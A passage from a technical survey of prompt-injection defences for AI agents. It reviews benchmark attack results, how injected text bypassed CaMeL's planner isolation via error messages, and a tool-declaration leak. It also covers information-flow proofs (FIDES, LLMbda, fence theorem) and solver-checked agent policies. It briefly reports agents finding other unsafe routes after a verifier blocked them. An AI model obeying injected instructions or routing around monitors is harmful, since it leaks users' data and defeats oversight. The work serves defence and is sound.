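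The defence reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also required about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

*AgentDyn* shows this loss of usefulness much more clearly. Li and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require replanning, and in each the agent must also follow a harmless instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Combined with attacks, they make 560 test cases. With GPT-4o and Progent, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 6.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 53.3% undefended. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks with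 any of the four language models tested. *AgentDyn*'s attacks use AgentDojo's fixed template, so it is a harder test of usefulness than AgentDojo but not an adaptive test of security.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, had already tried an attack similar to the one that Narisetty and colleagues left for future work. They had a language model rewrite each injection so that, where possible, it needed only tools that the user's task would call anyway. This doubled the success rate against CaMeL, from 0.95% to 1.90%, and quadrupled it against IsolateGPT, another system that plans before it acts, from 0.48% to 1.91%. The rates stayed low even though they had switched off the part of CaMeL that needs handwritten policies, which might have blocked some of these attacks. But they made little effort to optimise the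 rewritten injections, and they expect better ones to do more damage.

Results also depend on the monitor's implementation. *A2M* (2026) reports optimised attacks on an agent with a control modelled on FIDES, which labels data as untrusted or confidential and checks the labels before later tool calls. Between 11% and 23% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to an agent that writes free-form commands on the command line. Neither measurably improved security. Progent's rules are written for structured tool calls, so the adapted version had to split each command into parts before checking it. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations, and *A2M* limits its own to the configuration it tested.

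### Finding what the formal model leaves out

An attacker deals with the running system, which includes whatever the people who wrote the formal model forgot or got wrong.

CaMeL's planning language model is supposed never to see untrusted text. A separate language model reads that text and does not control which tools the agent uses. In one of the benchmark runs that Ji and colleagues analysed, the planner's program tried to convert a restaurant review into a number and crashed. The error message quoted the review, including the injected instruction, and the system sent the message back to the planner for debugging. The planner then added the attacker's hotel booking to the repaired program. The error message had bypassed the separation between the two models. The researchers then built an attack on IsolateGPT using the same idea, that untrusted text can reach the planner by an overlooked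 route.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes another false assumption, this time about a tool. The person setting up the system had declared the tool free of side effects, but it kept the body of a private email from one call and returned it in reply to the next. CaMeL labelled the reply as public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the same email directly. Without the false declaration, CaMeL's default policy would have denied the first call to the tool. A proof that took the declaration as a premise would have been valid but would not have prevented the leak.

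A system can also be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. One of CaMeL's guarantees is that only trusted information determines which tools the agent calls and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that this guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together.

Somebody has to find a route like the error message before they can add it to the formal model and try to prove that no text gets through it, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract and sort the attacks in 932 papers. Since 2024, about 18% of newly reported attacks have been of a kind not yet in their classification, though they warn that gaps in the extraction could distort this figure. They also sorted attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique. AgentDojo tests two of these, and AgentDojo, InjecAgent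 and HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, together cover at most six. A defence can pass all three benchmarks without facing any attack that tries to disrupt the service or run up its costs.

### What a failed attack is worth

How much a failed attack should reassure Alice depends on how likely it was to succeed if her assistant has a weakness. Let $W$ mean that a weakness exists, let $F$ mean that the attack fails, and let $q$ be the probability that this attacker finds the weakness if there is one. Without a weakness the attack is certain to fail, so by Bayes' rule

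$$\frac{P(W \mid F)}{P(\text{not } W \mid F)} = (1-q)\,\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)}.$$

A failed attack multiplies the odds of a weakness by $1-q$, where $q$ is the chance that the attack finds a weakness if one exists. Usually $q$ is unknown, because nobody knows which systems have weaknesses that the attacker missed. The 29 scenarios of Nasr and colleagues are a rare exception, because people broke all of them, so every scenario is known to have a weakness. The fixed template succeeded in none, so its $q$ was near zero and its failure was almost no evidence of security. For the search attack, $q$ was about 0.69. After a failed search, someone who had thought a weakness 50% likely should lower that to about 24%, and someone who had started at 90%, a reasonable estimate for a new filter after all twelve defences had failed, should lower it to about 74%.

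Effort affects $q$, but not always smoothly. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel scored uniformly badly at first. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved quickly. A tester who had stopped before that point would have reported a failed attack. The search attack, by contrast, mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect fresh starts to help more than longer runs.

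The attacker's skill matters at least as much. Ji and colleagues attacked MELON with handwritten templates tailored to its components and succeeded 4.5% of the time. Attacks that used search succeeded between 71% and 95% of the time, depending on the language model. The two experiments used different language models, which may account for some of the gap. Both attacks count as adaptive, so the label alone is little indication of how hard the attackers tried.

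Knowledge of the defence also helps attackers. On an agent built on Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend giving testers full knowledge of the defence and reporting how much computing power and how many queries they used. They cite tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many forbidden questions. This result is far more informative than a failed attack of unknown effort, although the tests covered only one goal and a prototype.

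Testers can also check that their attack can succeed by running it with the defence switched off or weakened. Zheng and Yang did this by removing individual checks from their prototype. Failed attacks, like repeated runs, add to the evidence only if they differ from one another.

By these standards, Ma and colleagues provide the better evidence for Progent. Their attack had raised the success rate against four other defences on the same agent, so it is unlikely to have failed against Progent because it was weak in general. The handwritten template of Narisetty and colleagues has not been shown to work against other defences in this way. But Ma and colleagues' attack works by rewording, and the other four defences may have been more vulnerable to that than Progent, whose rules check tool calls regardless of the wording that prompted them. An attacker who looked for harmful actions that the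 rules allow might have a much higher $q$ against Progent than either of these attacks.

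## Soundness proofs that treat the language model as an adversary

An injected email works only if the language model follows the instructions in it, and testers cannot tell whether a better-worded email would have succeeded. A soundness proof avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker can make the model produce any output, then showing that the code around the model still prevents the bad event. The proof does not use the network's weights.

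The assumption takes different mathematical forms. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE and treats the language model as a black box that may attempt any action at any time. Garby and colleagues let the language model's replies follow any probability distribution, and Dongol lets the attacker choose how the language model reacts to each text. A language model that was more easily manipulated would attempt harmful actions more often, but the theorems would still hold.

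Testers can also treat the language model as an adversary. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the AgentDojo run, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. Across 609 pairs of task and attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite the enforcement. In 14 of them, the harmful call was of the same type as one the task needed, so the rules could not distinguish the two. In the other four, a rule was missing. The result of such a test does not depend on how well the attack is worded, but the test covers only the harmful calls that the benchmark lists.

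### Noninterference and labels

The classical property to prove is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Let $\mathrm{Obs}_M(s, a)$ be everything an observer sees when the agent runs with secret $s$, attacker's text $a$, and a language model that behaves in manner $M$. Leaving randomness aside for now, noninterference means that

$$\text{for all } M, a, s_1, s_2:\quad \mathrm{Obs}_M(s_1, a) = \mathrm{Obs}_M(s_2, a).$$

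Alice's assistant violates this if it has no fence. If the language model obeys the email, the attacker's server logs one address when her account number is 12345678 and a different one when it is 87654321.

Noninterference is stronger than the claim that the account number never appears in a web address. An attacker could use an email to ask for an address containing the digits in reverse, or for one page if the number is even and another if it is odd, and noninterference excludes both. It can also protect integrity, in which case the attacker's text varies between the two runs and the outcomes the attacker must not influence have to stay the same.

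Programs usually enforce the property with labels. Each piece of data carries one label for secrecy (public or secret) and one for integrity (trusted or untrusted). Anything the program computes from several inputs gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, called the join and written $\sqcup$:

$$(\text{trusted, secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted, public}) = (\text{untrusted, secret}).$$

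When Alice's account number and the attacker's email end up in the same prompt, the program labels the reply secret and untrusted, even if it is a bland summary, because the language model may have used anything in the prompt. Before each tool call, the program compares the arguments' labels with what the tool permits. Fetch sends data to the public web, so the program refuses to run it with a secret argument, however the attacker worded the email.

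A finer label can list the people who may read a document. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If a text draws on one document that Alice, Bob and Carol may read and another that Bob, Carol and Dan may read, only Bob and Carol may read the text.

Labels on data don't catch every leak. A program that fetches page 0 if the account number is even and page 1 if it is odd reveals whether the number is even, although it never copies the number and both addresses are public. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. Catching it also requires a label for the program's current position, so that everything the program does inside a branch inherits the label of the condition.

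### FIDES and explicit secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that enforces two main policies. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if its labels are trusted, and a call that sends data out may go ahead only if all recipients are allowed to read that data.

A simple agent under these policies soon becomes useless, because the first email it reads makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores restricted data in variables and shows the language model only the variables' names. Suppose Alice asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The language model requests the emails, which go into a variable. It then calls a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable, and sends the result to the colleague without reading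 it. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it can't change the recipient, because the first model chose every call on the basis of trusted text.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the emails before it can continue, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. The second language model can then return a yes or no. A policy may accept this answer even though it comes from an untrusted source, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

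The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is called explicit secrecy. Take any run of the agent and let $g$ be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two sets of data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

Since $g$ is the same on both sides, the definition does not cover cases where a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls, so it permits implicit flows. One of Dongol's test cases sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on Alice's private notes, and it satisfies explicit secrecy because both digits are public constants. Twenty-seven such choices are enough to reveal an eight-digit account number. The guarantee also does not cover timing or the length of network packets, and the proof treats the language model as a deterministic function.

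Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. After looking up Alice's account number, her assistant could not fetch any web page, even one unrelated to her account.

### LLMbda's theorem

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference that does cover implicit flows. Their theorem applies to every program in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, whereas the FIDES guarantee applies to one agent loop.

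The LLMbda language has built-in support for conversations with a language model. The command *send* adds a prompt to the current conversation, and *recv* gets the reply, reads it as code and runs it. The command *fork* runs a computation on a temporary copy of the conversation, and *clear* empties the conversation. To question a language model about an untrusted email without affecting the main conversation, a programmer forks, clears the copy and sends the email there. FIDES and CaMeL build this isolation into their architecture, while an LLMbda programmer can write it in a few lines of code.

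Every value carries a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of all the messages sent. Code in the language model's reply runs under the conversation's label, and all its results inherit that label, whatever the code does. Tools can check labels before acting, so a payment tool can refuse a recipient labelled untrusted.

Branches need an extra rule. A program might tell the language model "x = false", send the correction "x = true" only if some secret is true, and then ask for the value of x. Labelling the conversation secret when the correction goes out is not enough, because if the secret is false, the program never sends the correction, the conversation stays public, and the answer "false" reveals the secret. LLMbda prevents this by stopping the program when it tries to send the correction. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL lacks an equivalent check.

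Under this rule, the program stops if the secret is true and continues if it is false, so an observer who sees whether it stops learns one bit. Most label-tracking systems allow such leaks, and a guarantee that permits them is called termination-insensitive.

Garby and colleagues had to define what this means for a program with random outcomes. For an observer at level $m$, let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ give the probability of each visible outcome in two runs whose inputs differ only in what the observer may not see. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the program gets stuck or never finishes. The theorem is that $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are always compatible, meaning that some $\omega$ exists with

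$$\mu_0 \le \omega, \qquad \mu_1 \le \omega, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1,$$

where the inequalities hold for each outcome $q$ separately.

For example, suppose a program prints A half the time with one account number and B half the time with another, and otherwise gets stuck. The two behaviors are compatible because $\omega$ can give A and B a probability of one half each. The observer can tell the account numbers apart, but only because the program gets stuck so often. If the program instead printed A 60% of the time with the first number and B 60% of the time with the second, the probabilities in $\omega$ would have to add up to at least 1.2, so the theorem rules this program out.

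The distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the program's chance of not finishing, averaged over the two secrets. If that chance is 2% with one secret and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 0.03. The two distributions are identical if the program always finishes. The bound applies only to a single run, so an attacker who can restart the agent many times may learn something from each stop.

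### How the proof works

The theorem is hard to prove because two runs with different secrets may do completely different things, including running code that did not exist when the program started. In an earlier proof for a simpler language, Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar cut the secret-dependent parts out of the program text in advance. This is impossible when a language model writes part of the program during the run.

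Garby and colleagues instead define a second way of executing the same program. It follows the normal rules until a label rises above what the observer may see. At that point it skips the computation and returns an empty dummy value. Let $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ be the outcome probabilities of the two runs under this skipping execution. The proof needs three facts about them:

1. Each visible outcome is at least as likely as under normal execution, so $\mu_0 \le \omega_0$ and $\mu_1 \le \omega_1$. Intuitively, a computation that the program skips cannot get it stuck.
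2. The two runs give the same result, $\omega_0 = \omega_1$, because the skipping execution never uses the parts in which they differ.
3. The probabilities under skipping add up to at most one.

Put together, these give

$$\mu_0 \le \omega_0 = \omega_1 \ge \mu_1,$$

so the common value serves as the $\omega$ that the definition of compatibility asks for. The full skipping semantics has 76 rules, and Lean has checked the proof.

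Garby and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the security theorem to the interpreter, which is itself a Lean function. The theorem concerns a table that lists a reply for every possible conversation at every point in the run. For any fixed table, the interpreter is deterministic. If the table's replies are drawn at random using the language model's probabilities, the interpreter's results follow exactly the distribution that the security theorem is about. In a live run, the interpreter gets each reply when it needs it by calling the real language model over the network.

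The proofs treat the network call as an unknown function and assume that each reply depends only on the current conversation and fresh randomness. A provider that secretly carried information from one conversation to another would violate this assumption.

### Endorsement, and the two successful attacks

Strict label tracking makes some reasonable tasks impossible. If Alice asks an agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, the payment details come from an untrusted source. For such cases, LLMbda has a command called *endorse*, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. It is safest for values with few possibilities. For example, an agent might sort an email into one of eight categories and use the category as the subject line of a reply. The sender of the email then controls at most three bits of the subject line.

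*Endorse* changes only the integrity label. Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee holds however often a program endorses data and whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies. The integrity guarantee is weaker, since the program can waive it by using *endorse*. In their agent, Randori, the language model decides what to endorse when it writes its plan, before it has seen any untrusted data, but an overly permissive plan could endorse anything. If an attacker has taken over the language model completely, the integrity guarantee holds only for plans without *endorse*.

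The two attacks that succeeded in the 1,296 attacked runs depended on *endorse*, because the plan had endorsed the file whose contents the attacker replaced. Without *endorse*, both the attack and the honest task fail. The table compares Randori with reruns of CaMeL on the same banking tasks. CaMeL's attack counts include only the runs that finished.

| System | Language model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
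|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without *endorse* | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without *endorse* | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
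| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Randori completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does with policies off, and far more than CaMeL does with policies on. The figures without attacks are rough because there are only 16 user tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completes 75.0% and CaMeL with policies on completes 37.5%, but the 95% intervals overlap. The difference is clearer under attack, at 65% ± 7 for Randori and 30% ± 8 for CaMeL with policies on.

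Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may account for part of its advantage. Its design also helps. An agent that retries after an error normally carries untrusted error messages into the next attempt. Randori avoids this by testing its plan on made-up data, where every message is trustworthy, and then running the finished plan once on the real account.

### Security relative to an obedient agent

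Some agents are meant to disclose private data. Dongol's example is an assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker asks for one, what the attacker receives depends on the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it does what Alice wants. One remedy is a release policy that lists what the agent may disclose, but somebody has to write one for each task.

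The assistant can also be secure even when its language model obeys an injected instruction. If an email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and the assistant complies, the attacker gets only what a polite request would have obtained.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks a pair of secrets $(s_1, s_2)$ if some attacker's text makes the two secrets look different to the attacker:

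$$\mathrm{leak}_X(s_1, s_2) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{there is an } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Obs}_X(s_1, a) \ne \mathrm{Obs}_X(s_2, a).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ include whatever was in the agent's memory at the start. The real agent $O$ is relatively secure with respect to the reference agent $V$ if

$$\mathrm{leak}_O(s_1, s_2) \Rightarrow \mathrm{leak}_V(s_1, s_2) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2.$$

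The two agents may leak the pair through different emails. The calendar assistant passes against the injection "send your calendar" because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same information. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

Dongol points out a weakness in this definition. Suppose an agent's normal job is to tell people whether they have guessed a secret correctly. For any two secrets, guessing one of them tells them apart, so the reference agent leaks the difference between every pair. The real agent then counts as relatively secure even if an injection makes it send the whole secret, which reveals far more than one guess would. A stricter version excludes this case by fixing the reference agent's input before the secrets are chosen.

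These complications do not arise for Alice's email summariser. Its plan sends nothing outside, so the reference agent leaks nothing, and relative security amounts to noninterference against an attacker who sees only the outgoing calls.

### The fence theorem

In Dongol's formal model, the attacker decides which texts the language model obeys, when it obeys them, and which tool call each text triggers. The call's arguments may depend on anything in the agent's memory.

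Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, gives no guarantee against an attacker who controls the language model. If the text can be recovered from its marked form, the attacker can choose a model that recovers it and follows the instructions in it. The search attacks of Nasr and colleagues came close to this worst case.

By the fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection can call. This holds for every plan, provided each injection is a single tool call and the language model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The agent also satisfies the stricter definition that excludes the guessing problem.

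Here is what happens when the fenced summariser processes the attacker's email.

| Step | What the assistant does | Tools left afterwards | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Alice's account number from a trusted record | Fetch, Inbox | Nothing |
| 2 | Reads the attacker's email, and the monitor withdraws Fetch | Inbox | Nothing |
| 3 | Obeys the email and requests Fetch with the account number, which the monitor denies | Inbox | Nothing |
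| 4 | Writes the summary for Alice | Inbox | Nothing |

The reference agent performs steps 1, 2 and 4 and waits at step 3. The denied call has no visible effect, so the two agents look the same from outside. If the language model obeyed five times instead of once, the reference agent would wait five times.

The proof generalizes this argument in two parts. The first shows that the agent departs from its plan only after reading untrusted content, and then only to request a fenced tool. The second shows that, from the first untrusted read onwards, the monitor denies every such request and its state stays the same. Together they show that every run of the real agent matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker's texts and visible calls. Neither part depends on what the plan is for, so the proof still holds when Alice asks for something else.

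The theorem covers only injections that call a fenced tool. If the monitor withdraws only Fetch, the theorem does not cover a request to Inbox that carries the account number, which matters if the attacker can see such requests. Because Alice's task needs only one email, her monitor could also withdraw Inbox immediately after allowing the read. The theorem would then cover every injection that consists of a single call.

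### Putting the fence in the right place

Dongol also considers plans that themselves disable the Send tool for the rest of the run by calling a Lock command. Three of the test cases differ only in when the plan calls Lock.

| Test case | Order of steps | What an injected Send call can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in memory |
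| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

Middle Fence can still leak private data. The assistant hasn't read the secret when the attack becomes possible, but it may remember private data from an earlier session, and the injected call can send that before the lock takes effect. Only Early Fence gives the attacker no opportunity to do this.

Agents that handle one request after another must eventually get their tools back. If the monitor restores the Send tool when Alice gives her next instruction, an old email may still be in the conversation, and the language model can then obey it. Dongol proves that the monitor can safely restore the tools at the start of a fresh session in which the language model retains nothing untrusted. Because such an agent never finishes, the theorem also requires that the language model cannot go on obeying injections forever.

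### Behaviour outside the theorem

The restriction to single calls excludes some realistic attacks. An injection might make the agent overwrite a variable with the account number, and the plan might later send that variable to the attacker. A fence doesn't stop this, because the plan would have made that call anyway. Dongol proves a separate result for injected programs when the system discards their changes to memory. This result requires the fence to cover reading as well as sending.

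The theorem also assumes a fixed schedule. A real language model receives the account number and may detect that the monitor has denied a call, and either could affect when it obeys. The theorem does not cover attacks that exploit this, though they would probably need another channel, such as timing, because the monitor would still deny Fetch to Alice's assistant.

Dongol also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It excludes agents whose language model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference agent. FIDES and LLMbda both allow such agents. Relative security covers only leaks. Integrity labels address the separate problem of an injection that makes an agent pay the wrong person without revealing anything.

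### The cost in completed tasks

If a monitor denies every call, relative security does not reflect the lost usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and is blocked too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, recommends measuring the safe success rate. This is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety rule, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

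Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion for FIDES with GPT-4o as the language model. They compared the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when nobody was attacking with the share completed by a basic agent that puts everything it reads into one conversation.

| Setting | Basic agent, policies off | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
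| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, neither agent let a real attack through. On average, enforcement cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. Most of the gap between FIDES and the unprotected agent is present even with FIDES's policies off, because GPT-4o often confused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger language model, handled them better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Better language models can't recover every task, because many banking tasks involve following instructions in a file, which the policies are designed to prevent.

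The measured loss of utility depends heavily on the tasks and the policies. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is far above the 37.5% in Garby and colleagues' banking reruns and the zero on *AgentDyn*.

One cause of lost tasks is label creep. Labels only become more restrictive as data moves through a system, so more and more of the agent's work becomes labelled secret or untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents to test how much a better layout can help. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, divided the calls among five agents, and counted the calls that introduced secret data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it.

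When four of the 20 calls introduced secret data, routing all messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Linking every agent directly to every other matched the ideal. Dividing the work among more agents also limited the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout lost some calls, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a controlled way to relax labels. The simulation involved no language models and assumed that an agent's label never becomes less restrictive.

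More precise rules can also reduce how much usefulness the agent loses. FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can then block only the outgoing emails that depend on both untrusted text and secret data. On AgentDojo, this approach stopped about as many attacks as standard label tracking and preserved substantially more of the agent's usefulness.

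An agent also has to recover when a verifier blocks its action. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of customer-service tasks that Dantas and colleagues review, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agents recovered from roughly 5% to 21% of blocked attempts. Some of the detailed figures are based on very few cases, such as three refusals in one retail setting, and Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has yet replicated the main result.

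Asking the user for approval can allow tasks that a fence would make impossible, such as answering an email after reading it. Dongol's test cases show that security depends on what the user is asked to approve. If Alice approves the use of the Send tool, an injected call can use up her approval first and send private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact text, an injected call gets through only if it sends that same text. Approval of the exact text is secure against an attacker who sees the messages, provided the language model does not keep obeying injections forever. An attacker who can also observe the messages' timing may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

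Each approval takes up the user's time, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts both approvals and failed tasks against an agent. Agents that tracked labels had to ask only about calls that failed a policy check. An agent without labels needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals to complete the same share of tasks.

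## Machine-checked proofs about policies and code

Dongol's fence theorem assumes that the monitor withdraws the right tools and that its code works. Alice can check both assumptions by eye because her monitor has one rule and two tools. This isn't possible for a company with thousands of rules, or for anyone whose assistant uses other people's code to open attachments. Computers can now check many of these assumptions by proof. A solver can show that a set of rules never allows a forbidden request, and a proof checker can confirm a proof about a library's compiled code, even if a language model wrote the proof.

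### Asking for a request that breaks the rule

A solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. If such values exist, it returns an example, and if none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. To prove that every request $x$ meets a requirement $\varphi$, one asks the solver for a request that violates it:

$$\varphi(x) \text{ holds for every } x \;\Leftrightarrow\; \neg\varphi(x) \text{ is unsatisfiable}.$$

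Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a language for writing short conditions such as access rules. The verifier turns a condition into a formula and passes it to the Z3 solver. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* describes the use of CEL in rules for what agents may access.

In one of Google's examples, an engineer assumes that every request arrives on a port (a numbered network channel) that is either above 1024 or no higher than 80. The solver looks for an exception, which would have to satisfy

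$$\text{port} \le 1024 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{port} > 80,$$

and returns port 81. If the engineer changes the 80 to 1024, the exception would have to be both at most 1024 and above 1024. The solver derives the contradiction from the two inequalities without trying any ports, so the result covers every integer.

Random testing would also have caught this mistake. The gap contains 944 of the 65,536 possible port numbers, so about one random test in 69 would hit it. But if the rule failed for only one 64-bit customer number, random tests would almost never find it, while the solver would still find it just as easily.

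Another of Google's examples has several conditions. A policy admits a program to a computing cluster if it is privileged and bound for production, or if the requester is an administrator or has approval:

$$\text{allow} = (\text{privileged} \land \text{production}) \lor \text{admin} \lor \text{approved}.$$

Access requires being an administrator or having approval. The solver therefore searches for a request where allow is true and admin and approved are both false. It finds a privileged production request from a user who belongs to no groups. Without the faulty first condition, no such request could exist, because allow would require admin or approved to be true.

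Alice's fence fits the same pattern. Let $\text{read}$ be true once the assistant has read an email, and let the monitor allow a call if

$$\text{tool} = \text{Inbox} \;\lor\; (\text{tool} = \text{Fetch} \land \neg\text{read}).$$

A violation would be an allowed Fetch call with $\text{read}$ true. The first half of the rule doesn't allow this call, since the tool is not Inbox, and the second half doesn't, since $\text{read}$ is true. The proof takes the value of $\text{read}$ as an input, so if the monitor's code fails to set it after an email, the proof remains valid but the account number can still leak.

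A result of "unsatisfiable" describes the formula, so it applies to the policy only if the formula encodes the policy faithfully. For example, if the policy language raises an error when a number becomes too large, but the formula allows numbers of any size, the solver may miss a request that triggers the error. Amazon tests its policy language, Cedar, against a formal model to find mismatches between the code and the mathematics.

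Google's verifier returns "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function that it cannot interpret. Google guarantees that every violation the verifier reports is real, which spares programmers false alarms. For security, a "Verified" result for a policy that has a hole matters more than a false alarm. Anyone relying on the verifier should treat an inconclusive result as unproved and check the depth limit it uses for nested data.

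### Policy provers for agents

OpenShell, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the outside. While the agent runs, a supervisor outside it checks its outgoing requests against a policy, and can let the agent read through an interface but not write through it. A separate policy prover uses logic to check whether the permissions the policy grants stay within boundaries set by the operator. This check covers permissions that come from connected services, which an operator could easily overlook.

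Watson (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, a contribution to the system's code, narrowed the prover to two questions: whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write when it is meant to have read-only access. For Alice's assistant without a fence, data can leave because Fetch can carry it out. Watson also fixed a bug that had made the data-leak check ignore one of the policy's settings, so that its answer could be correct for a different policy from the one the operator had written.

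AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a similar service called Greenlight, in preview since December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules for an agent from material such as company procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. After the company approves the rules, a gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks any that break the rules.

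Only the reasoning about the rules is a proof. Blocking calls depends on ordinary code that has to intercept every call and apply the rules correctly, and drafting the rules depends on a language model and the people who approve its work.

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That fairly describes the step from formal rules to a verdict, but not the step from English to formal rules. UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* reports a more careful claim by Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, that the service can check all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model.

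### Errors in translation

Suppose a bank has the rule "never send account details to outsiders". A language model might translate this into a formula under which a message to an address outside the bank must not contain the account number. A solver could prove that the monitor enforces this formula in every case. Even if the proof is correct, instructions injected through an email could still make the assistant leak the number by putting it in the address of a web page it fetches, because the formula only covers messages with a recipient.

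Automated Reasoning checks, a related AWS product, compares a chatbot's answers with a formal policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports accuracy of up to 99%, but only where the translation from ordinary language into logic is unambiguous. This figure is a rate, and it excludes ambiguous sentences, which are the most likely to cause trouble. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

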